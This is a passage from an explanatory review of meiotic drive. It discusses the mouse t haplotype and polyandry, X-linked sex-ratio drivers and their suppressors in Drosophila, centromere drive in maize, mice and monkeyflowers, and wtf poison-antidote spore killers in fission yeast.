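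The amount of polyandry needed to eliminate t follows from a small change to the earlier calculation. Suppose that a fraction m of females mate with two males and that t is rare, so that a carrier's rival is nearly always normal. If the carrier fathers a share s of the offspring in a contested litter, his overall success relative to a normal male is 1 − m(1 − 2s). The growth factor for t changes from 1/2 + k to

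1/2 + k(1 − m(1 − 2s)).

With k = 0.9 and s = 0.113, this factor falls below 1 when m is above about 57%. The fuller model in the 2020 study gives 58%. With s = 0.36, the factor stays above 1 even if every female mates twice.

The 2020 study then measured polyandry in the barn. Of 682 litters born between 2006 and 2010, 47% had more than one father. Some females must have mated with two males but had pups by only one, so the team estimated that 61% had mated with more than one male. Of 3,126 newborns, 11.8% were carriers. Carrier males had as many offspring as normal males when they had no competition, but had fewer than normal males when they had rivals, and the gap grew with the number of rivals.

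The model therefore predicts that t will eventually die out in the barn, but the margin is small, and the 95% confidence interval for the threshold (52 to 74%) contains the whole interval for the mating rate (56 to 66%). The mating rate estimate of 61% isn't fully independent of the theory it supports, because the team used the laboratory figure for sperm competition to calculate how many double matings they had missed. There is good evidence that sperm competition keeps t's frequency down, but it doesn't establish that t will disappear.

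The frequency of t may vary so much from place to place because t is so close to the threshold. A carrier's disadvantage matters less when t is common, because its rival is often another carrier, than when t is rare and nearly every rival is normal. A small change in how often females mate with several males can therefore determine whether t persists. In the barn, females mated with several males more often when the population was dense, and surveys have found t to be less common in larger populations.

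Emigration could account for part of the decline in the barn. Earlier work on the barn mice had found that carriers were more likely to emigrate, perhaps because t does better where there is less sperm competition, and *Experiments confirm a dispersive phenotype associated with a natural gene drive system* supports a link between t and dispersal. But emigration is a poor explanation for low frequencies everywhere, since a carrier that leaves one population may join another.

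### Why are there so few suppressors?

The t haplotype is two to three million years old, so suppressors should have had time to evolve. There are reports of them in laboratory mice, but *Controlling invasive rodents via synthetic gene drive and the role of polyandry* finds little or no evidence of any in the wild. *Mendelian inheritance of t haplotypes in house mouse (Mus musculus domesticus)* reports fair transmission in field populations, which might be a sign of suppression. But partial haplotypes could produce the same result without any suppressor, and in some places up to 45% of mice have them.

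Mating conditions can also weaken drive. Lenington (1991), in *Behavioral reduction in the transmission of deleterious t-haplotypes by wild house mice*, found that males transmitted t considerably less often when they mated with a female that had just given birth. In the crosses by Lindholm and colleagues, t appeared in 78.6% of surviving offspring when both parents were carriers, compared with the 90.7% expected after allowing for embryos that die. This shortfall depended on the mother carrying t, so it is not evidence of a suppressor elsewhere in the genome.

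Manser and colleagues suggested in 2011 that suppressors may never have been needed, because polyandry already kept t rare. This has some support, since if 12% of adults carry t and mate at random, fewer than 1% of embryos would die from having two copies, compared with 20% at the frequency predicted without polyandry. But a suppressor that stopped the distorters from damaging sperm would also help carrier males compete with normal ones. That advantage should favour the suppressor even while t is rare, so the lack of suppressors is still a puzzle.

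The 2011 study also suggested that genes for multiple mating could count as a kind of suppressor, since they reduce the success of t without changing what happens inside the male. But natural selection could have spread such genes because of t only if the tendency to mate with several males is heritable and females that do so leave more offspring in populations with t. The 2020 study found neither in the barn, though it had little power to detect an advantage because only about 1% of matings would have been between two carriers. On present evidence, t is rare mainly because the sperm of carrier males compete badly and embryos with two copies die. Multiple mating makes the sperm disadvantage much larger, but it may have evolved for reasons unrelated to t.

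## Sex-ratio chromosomes: a driving X against the rest of the genome

In fruit flies, as in mammals, females have two X chromosomes and males have an X and a Y. A father passes his X to every daughter and his Y to every son. A male whose X disables the sperm carrying his Y therefore has mostly daughters. *Non-Mendelian transmission of X chromosomes* reports that Gershenson described the first such sex-ratio chromosome in 1928, in the fly *Drosophila obscura*, and traced the excess of daughters to a factor on the X.

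Presgraves and colleagues count more than 20 independent drivers on the sex chromosomes of *Drosophila* species, and only one, SD, on any other chromosome. This is partly because breeders notice a missing sex far more easily than a skewed ratio of two similar chromosomes. But drive also evolves more easily on sex chromosomes, because X and Y do not recombine in these flies. Any factor on the X can therefore drive against any target on the Y without the risk of producing suicide chromosomes, as *Hybrid Sterility, Genetic Conflict and Complex Speciation* points out.

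### Why sons become valuable

Suppose a male has ten offspring. With fair meiosis, his X goes to five daughters. With complete drive, all ten offspring are daughters who inherit his X, and none inherits his Y. Genes on the autosomes, the chromosomes other than X and Y, pass to sons and daughters alike, so an autosomal allele reaches half of the ten either way. Whether drive puts that allele at a disadvantage depends on how many offspring daughters have compared with sons.

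R. A. Fisher explained in 1930 why sex ratios tend to be even, and according to *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. I*, Carl Düsing had made a similar argument in 1884. Every individual has one father and one mother, so the males of a generation together have exactly as many offspring as the females. If males are rarer, the average male therefore has more offspring than the average female.

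Suppose the male's offspring grow up in a generation of 300 females and 100 males, who together produce 1,200 young, so females average four each and males twelve. His ten daughters then give him 40 grandchildren. If an autosomal suppressor restores fair transmission, he has five sons and five daughters instead, who give him 60 + 20 = 80 grandchildren. This doubles the suppressor's chances of reaching that generation. If the offspring's generation had 200 females and 200 males, everyone would average six, and he would have 60 grandchildren with or without the suppressor.

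If a fraction f of the population is female, a suppressor multiplies the number of grandchildren of a male with complete drive by 1/(2(1 − f)). The factor is 1.25 when 60% of the population is female and 5 when 90% is. Selection for suppressors therefore grows as the driver spreads, both because the population becomes more female and because more males carry the driver. A suppressor also saves sperm, a gain these figures leave out. A suppressor on the Y does better still, because without it a male with complete drive has no sons to inherit his Y.

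Meanwhile the driving X gains at any sex ratio, though not as fast as an autosomal driver of the same strength. Let F and M be the numbers of females and males with one copy of a rare driving X, in a population of constant size where each individual has two offspring on average. A carrier female passes it to half a daughter and half a son on average. A carrier male passes it to 2k daughters, where k is now the share of his working sperm that carry the X. In the next generation,

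F′ = F/2 + 2kM and M′ = F/2.

The number of carriers soon settles into growth by a constant factor λ, which satisfies λ² = λ/2 + k, so

λ = 1/4 + √(1/16 + k).

This growth factor is 1 when k = 1/2 and about 1.28 when k = 1. A costless autosomal driver that is in every sperm of its male carriers would grow by a factor of 1.5. The driving X grows more slowly because it spends about two thirds of its time in females, where it does not drive.

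The evolutionary biologist W. D. Hamilton pointed out in 1967 that a sex-chromosome driver can wipe out a population if nothing checks it. An autosomal driver that reaches fixation may make a population less fertile, but both sexes remain. As a driving X approaches fixation, however, nearly every male fathers only daughters, until too few males remain to mate with them. Price, Verspoor and Wedell (2019), in *Ancient gene drives*, cite laboratory populations of *Drosophila pseudoobscura* in which a driving X spread quickly and caused extinction. Extinction was less likely when females mated with several males, for much the same reason that multiple mating holds back the t haplotype in mice.

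### Three drivers in *Drosophila simulans*

*D. simulans*, a close relative of the species in which SD occurs, has at least three systems of X-linked drive, called Paris, Winters and Durham. In males with Paris drive, the two copies of the Y fail to separate in meiosis. *Sequence Analysis of the Segmental Duplication Responsible for Paris Sex-Ratio Drive* (Fouvry, Ogereau and colleagues, 2011) describes one of the mutations involved, a duplicated stretch of the X about 37,500 bases long that spans six genes.

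Price and colleagues describe how Paris drive spread through wild populations from southeast Africa over about two decades, reaching islands in the Indian Ocean and, to the north, Egypt. Populations became strongly female-biased as it arrived. Within a few years, suppressors on the autosomes and the Y followed and brought the sex ratio back to normal, as expected from Fisher's argument. The speed of this response suggests that the suppressors were already present at low frequency or arrived with migrants, but it isn't clear from the surveys which happened.

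Geneticists understand the suppression of Winters drive in more detail. The driver is an X-linked gene called *Dox* (Distorter on the X), which disrupts the development of Y-carrying sperm, so more than 80% of offspring are daughters. Tao, Araripe and colleagues found in *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans. II* (2007) that *Dox* had very little capacity to encode a protein. Later work predicts that it does encode one, a protamine like those that pack the DNA of developing sperm. Nobody has yet identified the target on the Y.

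The main suppressor, *Nmy* (Not much yang), evolved from *Dox* when a cell turned *Dox* RNA back into DNA and inserted the copy into chromosome 3. The copy contains part of its sequence twice, in opposite directions, so its RNA folds back on itself into a double-stranded hairpin. Cells cut this hairpin into pieces about 21 bases long. Because the pieces match *Dox* RNA, they guide the cell's machinery to silence it, a process called RNA interference. *Nmy* blocks the driver's product, so it does not need to protect the Y or repair any damage.

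Tao and colleagues also bred males in which both *Nmy* and *Dox* were defective, and these males' offspring had a normal sex ratio. A male without a working *Nmy* therefore fathers too many daughters because *Dox* is active, not because sperm development requires *Nmy* for something else.

*Dox* has several relatives on the same X, and a second hairpin gene, *Tmy* (Too much yin), helps to silence this family. Presgraves and colleagues count five *Dox*-like genes in *D. simulans* and twelve in each of its two closest relatives, *D. mauritiana* and *D. sechellia*, but none in species outside this group. Each of the three species has two autosomal hairpin genes, whose small RNAs appear to match different subsets of the drivers. The species separated only about 250,000 years ago, so both drivers and suppressors have multiplied or changed quickly.

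### How a cross exposes a silent driver

A wild population in which everyone has *Nmy* has an even sex ratio, so counting sons and daughters doesn't reveal *Dox*. One way to find such a driver is to disable its suppressor. *Essential and recurrent roles for hairpin RNAs*, a 2023 study of *D. simulans*, reports that drivers with no visible effect in ordinary males become active when mutations remove the hairpin genes.

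A geneticist who does not know the suppressor can cross the suspect X into flies from a population or species that never had the driver, then keep crossing the descendants to that stock. Each generation replaces more of the original autosomes, along with any suppressors they carry. If males with the transferred piece of X start to father mostly daughters, that piece contains a driver that was suppressed in its original population. *Gene flow mediates the role of sex chromosome meiotic drive* reports that a small region of the *D. mauritiana* X caused a modest excess of daughters in *D. simulans*. The region did not match the position of any of the three known *D. simulans* drivers, so it probably contains a new one.

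Known suppressors can also help classify a driver. *An X-Linked Sex Ratio Distorter in Drosophila simulans* tested a newly found distorter with a stock that had both *Nmy* and *Tmy*. Both suppressors work in a single copy, so they should have stopped Winters or Durham drive. Of the sons' 4,208 offspring, 80.5% were still female. This supports, but does not prove, the conclusion that the distorter is neither of these.

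This method does not always work, because a driver released from its suppressors may make a hybrid male sterile. The best-known example involves two subspecies of *D. pseudoobscura*, one from the United States and one from around Bogota in Colombia. Sons of Bogota mothers and American fathers are nearly sterile, but produce a few offspring when old, most of them daughters. As Edvalson and Larracuente explain, both the sterility and the excess of daughters map to one gene on the Bogota X, *Overdrive*, which has no visible effect on the sex ratio within the Bogota subspecies because it is completely suppressed there.

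*Overdrive* also matters for other drivers. In *Selfish chromosomes exploit a germline checkpoint to eliminate competing gametes*, Ridges, Bladen and King (2026) report that males are fertile without the gene, but selfish chromosomes need it to eliminate the sperm they target. This supports the checkpoint proposed for SD. Such a driver only has to damage competing sperm enough to trigger the checkpoint.

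Suppressed drivers are unlikely to last for ever. According to *The fate of a suppressed X-linked meiotic driver* (2022), one that still harms its carriers should decline, while a harmless one drifts at random and may become fixed. A suppressed driver can start driving again if it mutates so that the suppressor no longer works on it, which biologists call escape from suppression.

### An old driver without suppressors

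The American *D. pseudoobscura* ought to have evolved suppressors of its Sex-Ratio chromosome (SR) by now. SR drives almost completely in males, with over 99% of their working sperm carrying an X, but not at all in females. In the second meiotic division, the Y condenses tightly and fails to separate properly, and the affected sperm do not develop. The few sons that SR males father are sterile and come from sperm with neither an X nor a Y (*Winter is coming*).

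*Extensive Recombination Suppression and Epistatic Selection Causes Chromosome-Wide Differentiation* (Fuller, Koury and colleagues, 2020) estimates that SR separated from the ordinary X about 813,000 years ago, while Price and colleagues put its age at more than a million years. SR makes up as many as 30% of X chromosomes near the border between the United States and Mexico, becomes rarer towards the north and is absent from Canada. This gradient has hardly changed since the 1930s. Large studies in the 1940s, 1970s, 1980s and 2010s should have found suppressors, but they found none on the Y or the autosomes.

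If 30% of males carry SR and father their proportional share of offspring, about 65% of the next generation is female. By the formula above, a suppressor that restored fair transmission would give a male with SR about 43% more grandchildren. The true figure is probably lower, because males with SR do badly in sperm competition, but selection for a suppressor still seems unlikely to be negligible. Biologists sometimes call the absence of suppressors the ancient gene drive paradox.

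There is a fairly good answer to the second puzzle, why SR has not taken over. Females with two copies of SR have fewer than half as many offspring as females with one or none. *An X-linked meiotic drive allele has strong, recessive fitness costs* (Larner, Price and colleagues, 2019) found that the harm was largely confined to females with two copies. Females also mate with more males in the north, where SR is rare. This difference is at least partly genetic, and in the laboratory females evolved to mate more often when SR was present. The mouse study near Zurich could not show this for t. Models suggest that multiple mating alone would not maintain a stable mixture of SR and ordinary X chromosomes, but that it might when combined with the harm to females.

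Neither factor explains the missing suppressors. Price and colleagues reject the idea that *D. pseudoobscura* is simply bad at evolving them, because the Bogota subspecies suppresses *Overdrive* completely. They doubt that the necessary mutations have failed to occur by chance, since the populations are large and have had so much time. They also think repeated cycles in which suppressors evolve and SR escapes are unlikely, because the chromosome and its effects have looked the same for 80 years and nobody has found the patchwork of suppressed and unsuppressed versions they would expect.

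### What the inversions show

SR has three inversions on the right arm of the X, called basal, medial and terminal from the centre of the chromosome outwards. They could keep the driver together with other genes on the X that strengthen it or help it avoid suppression. They cannot be there to keep the driver apart from a sensitive target, as the inversions of SD do, because SR's target is on the Y.

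Fuller and colleagues tested whether SR depends on a combination of this kind. Crossovers occasionally occur between the medial and terminal inversions, so the team bred females with SR until they obtained recombinant chromosomes, then measured how males transmitted them. Chromosomes with only the basal and medial inversions drove much more weakly than the full SR chromosome, and those with only the terminal inversion did not drive at all. Strong drive therefore needs at least one gene in each of these two regions.

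In nature, the same combination is almost always found intact. Ten surveys covering 26,459 X chromosomes found only about five recombinants. A low rate of crossing over can't explain this by itself. Earlier laboratory work estimated 0.0012 crossovers per female meiosis, and Koury (2022), in *Mitotic exchange in female germline stem cells*, found that they were at least four times as frequent. Even at the lower rate, and allowing for the third of X chromosomes that are in males, the association between the inversions would halve in fewer than 900 generations without selection. SR has probably existed for millions of generations. Selection must be removing the recombinants, and their weak or absent drive is an obvious reason.

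Fuller and colleagues compared DNA sequences around the inversions and estimated that the basal and medial ones arose about 800,000 years ago and the terminal one about 100,000 years later. Together with the breeding results, these dates suggest that SR began as a weak driver and later acquired a gene that made it stronger. The dates depend on assumptions about how fast sequences diverge, and we can't tell from them whether the added gene spread because it strengthened an unsuppressed driver or because it overcame a suppressor.

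### Suppressors that work against an older version

In *Drive, suppression and escape from suppression of a selfish chromosome*, Ridges, Bladen and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the history of SR. They found that suppressors of its ancestral version exist in flies today and that the SR chromosome shows signs of recent change. They propose that suppressors evolved against an early SR, that SR then changed so that they no longer worked, and that today's SR has no effective suppressors because new ones have yet to appear.

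The suppressors are the most important part of this evidence because living flies carry them. They weaken the objection that cycles of suppression and escape would have left visible traces. Earlier searches tested flies against the SR that is common now, so they would have missed a suppressor that works only on its predecessor. Nobody can observe the original escape, so the sequence of events remains an inference from the structure of the chromosome and the differences between its versions. A suppressor could also have spread for an unrelated reason, or could stop a weak driver merely because a weak driver is easier to stop. The published paper is more cautious than the 2025 preprint, stating that suppression and escape have "likely" shaped SR and that the lack of resistance "may" be temporary.

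The old suppressors also raise the question of when SR escaped them. Price and colleagues expect suppressors that no longer work to disappear if they reduce fitness. If SR escaped when the terminal inversion arose, some 700,000 years ago, the surviving suppressors must have done very little harm or have been useful for something else. A more recent escape would make their survival easier to explain, and would fit the signs of recent change.

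The preprint attributes the delay to a shortage of suitable mutations and calls the arms race "surprisingly slow". This explanation is plausible for a driver with several parts, but hard to test by waiting. Eighty years is short in the history of SR, so the lack of a suppressor in that time fits a long gap between suppressors about as well as it fits a driver that nothing can suppress.

In American populations, the rest of the genome may have evolved some tolerance of SR, which would reduce the harm it does without suppressing its drive. Bladen, Nam and Phadnis (2024), in *Transformation of meiotic drive into hybrid sterility in Drosophila*, moved SR into the genetic background of the Bogota subspecies, where it made males almost completely sterile. In American flies, males with SR are fertile enough to father large families of daughters. Tolerance would explain this difference, but so could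 changes that arose in Bogota for other reasons.

Another supposedly unsuppressed driver has since turned out to have suppressors. Price and colleagues listed *Drosophila subobscura*, whose driving X is confined to North Africa, among the species with stable and apparently unsuppressed drive. *Suppression of sex-ratio drive in Drosophila subobscura* (Lyth, Gill and Manser, 2025) reports suppression in about 13.5% of wild-derived flies from North African populations.

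## Female meiosis: chromosomes that compete for the egg

The drivers described so far all disable sperm. In females, only one of the four products of meiosis becomes the egg, so a chromosome can instead gain by getting into the egg more than half the time.

A chromosome moves during cell division because a structure called the spindle pulls it. The spindle is made of protein fibres called microtubules that stretch between opposite poles of the cell. They attach to each chromosome at its centromere, through a cluster of proteins called the kinetochore. In most animals and seed plants, the centromere is a short DNA sequence repeated many times.

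Drive requires more than unequal prospects for the four products. Akera, Chmátal and colleagues (2017), in *Spindle asymmetry drives non-Mendelian chromosome segregation*, list two further conditions. The paired chromosomes must differ in a way that affects their movement, and the two halves of the spindle must differ so that the egg's side is distinct from the other. Centromeres compete in the first division, as *Selfish centromeres and the wastefulness of human reproduction* explains. Crossing over does not occur at centromeres, so the first division always separates the mother's centromere from the father's, and the second separates identical copies.

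### Maize: knobs and motor proteins

Marcus Rhoades identified abnormal chromosome 10 (Ab10) in 1942 by its distinctive appearance under the microscope, according to *Mechanisms, Machinery, and Dynamics of Chromosome Segregation in Zea mays*. Ab10 has large blocks of repeated DNA, called knobs, away from its centromere. It also has genes for two kinesins, motor proteins that move along microtubules. Each kinesin acts on one of two kinds of knob repeat and pulls the knob towards a pole faster than the centromere travels.

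The four products of female meiosis in maize lie in a row, and only the lowest gives rise to an egg. *Unravelling the mystery of female meiotic drive* describes how knobs reach that cell. By the start of meiosis, each chromosome consists of two duplicates joined at the centromere. In a plant with one Ab10, a crossover between the centromere and the knob can leave both chromosomes of the pair with one knobbed duplicate and one without a knob. The first division sends one of these mixed chromosomes up and the other down. In the second division, the motors drag the knobbed duplicates to the two ends of the row, so the lowest cell gets a knob.

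Suppose that this mixing happens in a fraction c of meioses and that the motors never fail. In the remaining meioses, the lowest cell gets a knob half the time, so

k = c + (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2.

If crossovers shuffle the four duplicates thoroughly, a knobbed duplicate is equally likely to share its centromere with any of the other three, two of which have no knob. Then c is 2/3 and k is 5/6, or 83%, the top of the measured range of 70 to 83%. Ab10 therefore depends on crossovers between its knobs and its centromere, although inversions keep the knobs and the kinesin genes together.

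Drive requires more than fast-moving knobs. *Atypical centromeres in plants* reports that when Ab10 lacked a locus called *Smd1*, its knobs still moved like centromeres but no longer reached the egg more than half the time. Many ordinary maize chromosomes also have knobs, which are normally inert but drive when the plant has Ab10. Alleles close to those knobs share Ab10's advantage, so Ab10's success does not harm every other part of the genome.

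Plants with two copies of Ab10 produce fewer seeds and less viable pollen, and only about 6% of maize lines carry it. Presgraves and colleagues describe a possible suppressor: some ordinary chromosomes carry a cluster of six broken copies of one of the kinesin genes. These copies produce small RNAs that may silence the working gene, much as *Nmy* silences *Dox* in fruit flies.

### Mice: letting go on the wrong side

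In mice, biologists have filmed centromeres changing sides. Akera and colleagues crossed a laboratory strain that has large centromeres with a wild-derived strain that has small ones. In the egg cells of the hybrid daughters, many chromosome pairs have one centromere of each size. The large ones have six to ten times as much of the repeated centromere DNA. They also bind more kinetochore proteins, as Iwata-Otsubo, Dawicki-McKenna and colleagues (2017) found in *Expanded satellite repeats amplify a discrete CENP-A nucleosome assembly site on chromosomes*.

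The spindle forms in the middle of the egg cell with its two halves alike, so large centromeres attach to either side equally often. It then moves to the edge of the cell. The half nearest the edge will end up in the polar body, and signals from the edge chemically alter the microtubules there so that they hold chromosomes less firmly. Although biologists call large centromeres "stronger", they also attach less firmly than small ones, because they recruit more of the proteins that destabilise microtubules. A large centromere on the polar body's side therefore tends to detach, and the pair can then turn round and reattach with the large centromere towards the egg. Once there, it is less likely to detach again, so large centromeres end up in the egg more often than small ones.

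In *Molecular strategies of meiotic cheating by selfish centromeres*, Akera, Trimm and Lampson (2019) recorded 21 such turns. The large centromere moved to the egg's side in 17 of them (81%), and two of the other four soon reversed. To test whether the difference in destabilising proteins causes the bias, the team raised both centromeres to high levels of these proteins. They did this by fusing the active part of BUB1, an enzyme that attracts the proteins, to a protein that binds a DNA repeat found in similar amounts beside large and small centromeres. The large centromeres then no longer faced the egg more than half the time. A drug that blocks BUB1 also removed the bias, as did removing the difference between the two halves of the spindle in the 2017 experiments.

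These experiments measured which way chromosomes faced shortly before the division, not which ones the offspring inherited. Inheritance is hard to study in these hybrids because they have fused chromosomes that often go to the wrong cell and reduce fertility. The cross therefore gives no transmission ratio to compare with the maize figures.

Details of the mechanism are also unsettled. Wu, Lane and colleagues (2018), in *Spindle tubulin and MTOC asymmetries may explain meiotic drive in oocytes*, also saw chromosome pairs with unequal centromeres rotate, but earlier, while the chromosomes were still lining up. They attribute the bias to a greater density of microtubule material in the half of the spindle near the cell's edge. Walton and colleagues (2025), in *Spindle checkpoint can secure additional cheating time for selfish expanded centromeres*, report that expanded centromeres consistently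 attract more destabilising proteins but do not always drive. Time seems to matter too, since the 2019 study found that drive depends on slow progress through meiosis. A gene that sped up meiosis might therefore suppress drive without changing any centromere.

### Monkeyflowers: a driver about as common as it should be

The yellow monkeyflower, *Mimulus guttatus*, has a driving centromere whose harmful effects and frequency biologists have measured in a wild population. The variant, called D, is a version of chromosome 11 with a greatly expanded array of centromere repeats. Finseth, Nelson and Fishman (2021) report in *Selfish chromosomal drive shapes recent centromeric histone evolution in monkeyflowers* that female meiosis transmits D 58% of the time when it is paired with D⁻, the other version found in the species, and more than 98% of the time when it is paired with the version from a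 close relative, *Mimulus nasutus*. They argue that a variant can come this close to 100% only by acting as the centromere in the first division.

D makes up 35 to 45% of the copies of chromosome 11 at Iron Mountain in Oregon. Plants with two copies of D have 20% less viable pollen and 14 to 23% fewer seeds, while plants with one copy show little or no harm. This is close to the case Veller analysed, in which a driver that harms only homozygotes settles at a frequency of p = δ/s. The strength of drive, δ, is 0.16 in female meiosis and zero in male meiosis, an average of 0.08. The loss in homozygotes, s, is 0.17 to 0.215 when averaged over pollen and seeds. The predicted frequency is therefore 37 to 47%.

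This calculation assumes random mating and that a plant with 20% less viable pollen fathers 20% fewer seeds. Even so, its result agrees well with the observed frequency, unlike the results for SD in fruit flies or the t haplotype in mice.

### Why centromere proteins evolve so quickly

Centromere DNA differs widely even between closely related species, although centromeres do the same job in every dividing cell. Talbert and Henikoff (2025), in *Centromeres drive and take a break*, describe a fruit fly study that found that natural selection had also rapidly changed CENP-A (called CenH3 in plants), the protein that marks where the kinetochore forms. In 2001, Henikoff and colleagues proposed an explanation now known as the centromere drive hypothesis.

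According to the hypothesis, a centromere with extra repeats recruits more kinetochore proteins and so enters the egg more than half the time. It gains no advantage in males, where all four products of meiosis become sperm. There, a mismatch between the paired centromeres may halt meiosis or send chromosomes to the wrong cell. Natural selection then favours changes in centromere proteins that make the two centromeres behave alike, since these restore male fertility. Another expansion of the repeats can start the process again.

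Some evidence comes from comparing species. Talbert and Henikoff cite a survey of 17 groups of organisms in which CENP-A showed signs of such selection more often in animals and seed plants, whose female meiosis is asymmetric, than in ferns, mosses and fungi, whose meiosis is symmetric. Male ants have only one set of chromosomes and do not go through meiosis, so a driving centromere would do no harm in males. In the fire ant, centromere repeats make up about a third of each chromosome on average, as expected if nothing had held back their expansion. But nobody has observed these centromeres driving, and the groups in the survey differ in many other ways.

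The monkeyflower study tested the hypothesis more directly. Finseth and colleagues bred hybrids in which D was paired with either D⁻ or the *M. nasutus* chromosome, while the genes on other chromosomes varied from plant to plant. They identified the version of chromosome 11 inherited by each of more than 2,400 offspring. D reached 73% of eggs when paired with D⁻ and 93% when paired with the *M. nasutus* version, so much of the difference in drive depends on which chromosome 11 D is paired with. The 73% is well above the 58% in pure *M. guttatus*, which suggests that *M. nasutus* genes elsewhere in the genome allow stronger drive.

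The team found two other regions of the genome that weakly affect drive. One is centred on CenH3A, a gene for CenH3, but each region spans hundreds of genes. Plants with two *M. nasutus* copies of CenH3A transmitted D more often than plants with two *M. guttatus* copies, though the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.059).

In the wild population at Iron Mountain, CenH3A and seven neighbouring genes vary unusually little, a sign that one variant of this stretch spread recently because it was useful. Finseth and colleagues estimate that D spread 200 to 1,500 years ago. If the CenH3A variant was already present in the population, it spread roughly 70 to 600 years ago, which would fit a response to D. If it was a new mutation, it spread about 600 to 4,200 years ago.

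Talbert and Henikoff credit the region around CenH3A with part of the suppression of D, but the evidence is too weak to support that claim. Nobody has shown that the variant that spread reduces drive at Iron Mountain, and natural selection could have acted on a neighbouring gene or in response to another centromere. In *Putting the brakes on centromere drive in Mimulus*, Chang and Malik (2021) consider the claim that centromeres drive amply supported, and they treat the claim that centromere proteins evolve to suppress that drive as a separate one.

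The monkeyflower results also fit poorly with the hypothesis's original proposal that mismatched centromeres disrupt male meiosis. That would give plants with one copy of D poor pollen, but the harm appears in plants with two copies. It may come from harmful mutations trapped beside the centromere, since recombination is rare across a stretch of D with at least 387 genes.

Centromere proteins could also evolve quickly without suppressing drive. Talbert and Henikoff describe experiments on CENP-T, another kinetochore protein, in mice. Recent evolutionary changes to CENP-T reduced its binding to centromeres regardless of their DNA sequence and improved the survival of egg cells. This suggests that a driving centromere had already reached fixation and that the protein then changed to repair the damage. We would expect rapid evolution whether a centromere protein suppresses drive or repairs its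 damage afterward, so signs of selection alone can't show that the protein ever restored fair transmission.

### What a suppressor would gain

Selection for a suppressor of D is weak even though D is common. In a population where 40% of pollen carries D, about 23% (0.58 × 0.4) of the seeds from a plant with one copy of D have two copies. Under fair meiosis, 20% would. Plants with two copies lose about a fifth of their output, so a suppressor on another chromosome would raise the average output of this plant's offspring by about 0.6%, far less than the 43% estimated for a suppressor of SR in *D. pseudoobscura*.

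If D did no harm, a suppressor on another chromosome would gain nothing, because it enters half the eggs whether they carry D or D⁻, and all the resulting plants would be equally fertile. But the rival centromere, D⁻, loses copies to D whether or not D harms the plant, so natural selection favours resistance there even when drive is harmless. This may explain why the *M. nasutus* version is so vulnerable. The species mostly fertilises itself, so its plants rarely have two different centromeres in competition, and resistance would seldom help.

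The timing of the harm also matters. Finseth and colleagues point out that D persists at an intermediate frequency because its costs fall on homozygotes, and that this gives even a weak suppressor time to spread. A driver with no costs, or with costs in heterozygotes that its advantage outweighs, would probably reach fixation before a suppressor arose. If the driver were harmless, the plants would set as many seeds as before, and only a count of which chromosome the offspring inherited could reveal the bias before fixation.

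## Spore killers in fission yeast: poison and antidote in one gene

The *wtf* genes are a family in the fission yeast *Schizosaccharomyces pombe*, a single-celled fungus common in laboratories. Many are drivers that kill the spores that do not inherit them. Each of these drivers makes a poison that reaches all the spores and an antidote that stays in the spores that carry the gene. The name stands for "with Tf", because the genes usually lie next to remnants of a mobile piece of DNA called Tf.

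Fission yeast cells normally have one copy of each chromosome. When nitrogen runs out, two cells of opposite mating types can fuse into a cell with two copies, which then goes through meiosis and makes four spores inside a sac. Each spore can start a new colony, so yeast, unlike a male animal with his many sperm, has no surplus gametes to make up for the spores that are killed.

### Two proteins from one gene

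Biologists already knew of single-gene killers. In *Genes That Bias Mendelian Segregation*, Grognet, Lalucque and colleagues (2014) showed that each of two related genes in another fungus, *Podospora anserina*, both kills and protects. How one gene could do both was unclear until Nuckolls, Bravo Núñez and colleagues (2017) worked it out for the yeast gene *wtf4* in *wtf genes are prolific dual poison-antidote meiotic drivers*.

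The standard laboratory strain of fission yeast and *kambucha*, a strain from fermented tea, share 99.5% of their DNA sequence, yet their hybrids are nearly sterile. Researchers used crosses to trace part of the problem to a stretch of about 30,000 bases on chromosome 3 of *kambucha*, with *wtf4* near its centre. They then deleted one of the two copies of *wtf4* in pure *kambucha* cells, and identified dead spores with a dye that living spores keep out. Only 59% of spores were alive, compared with 92% in unaltered yeast, and 93% of the survivors carried the gene. When they deleted both copies, 92% of spores were again alive, so the yeast does not need *wtf4* to make spores.

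*wtf4* also drove when the team moved it elsewhere in the laboratory strain's genome. When only one chromosome carried the gene, 54% of spores survived, and 96% of the survivors had it. When both chromosomes carried it, the spores were healthy and transmission was fair. *wtf4* therefore needs no special target on the rival chromosome, unlike SD in fruit flies.

Yeast cells copy *wtf4* into two overlapping RNA messages. The long message starts at the beginning of the gene and encodes the antidote. The short one encodes the poison and starts inside the first intron, a stretch that the cell cuts out of the long message. The poison is the antidote protein without its first section.

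To test this, Nuckolls and colleagues disabled the starting points for the two proteins one at a time. A version that made only the antidote killed no spores and did not drive. When the other chromosome carried the working gene, the antidote-only version protected the spores that inherited it, and transmission was fair. A version that made only the poison left 14% of spores alive when the other chromosome had no *wtf4*. Only 38% of those survivors carried the poison-only version, so it killed more of the spores that inherited it than of those that didn't. The team then put the antidote-only version on one chromosome and the poison-only version on the other. About 45% of spores lived, and 88% of the 50 survivors they tested had the antidote-only version.

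Fluorescent labels showed that the poison appears before the first division of meiosis, when the cell still has both chromosomes, and later fills the whole sac. The antidote is concentrated in two of the four spores.

Nidamangala Srinivasa, Campbell and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Functional constraints of wtf killer meiotic drivers*, that poison proteins from across the family form clusters, and that this clustering is associated with toxicity. The antidote joins the clusters and, according to *Diverse mating phenotypes impact the spread of wtf meiotic drivers*, probably makes them harmless by sending them to the vacuole, where cells break down waste.

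In *A large gene family in fission yeast encodes spore killers*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2017) independently found two *wtf* killers, *cw9* and *cw27*, in a strain from Spanish grapes. Deleting either gene from one chromosome killed mainly the spores that inherited the deletion, while deleting it from both did no harm. The team also separated killing from protection. Removing the last ten amino acids of either protein stopped most of the killing but left the protection intact. Removing DNA in front of the gene weakened the protection but did not stop the killing. The second result fits the two-message account, since that DNA helps switch on the long message.

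Neither killer protects spores against the other. When one parent had *cw9* and the other had *cw27* at the same place on the chromosome, many spores of both kinds died.

### What recombination can and cannot break

Recombination can separate the genes of a two-gene killer such as SD, so that it kills its own carriers. Hu and colleagues point out that such killers have all evolved features that prevent this, and that a *wtf* killer doesn't need them. The whole gene, with the DNA that controls it, fits into about 1,900 bases, and the sequence that encodes the poison also encodes part of the antidote. If the rival chromosome has no *wtf* gene at that place, a crossover on either side of the killer moves the poison and antidote together.

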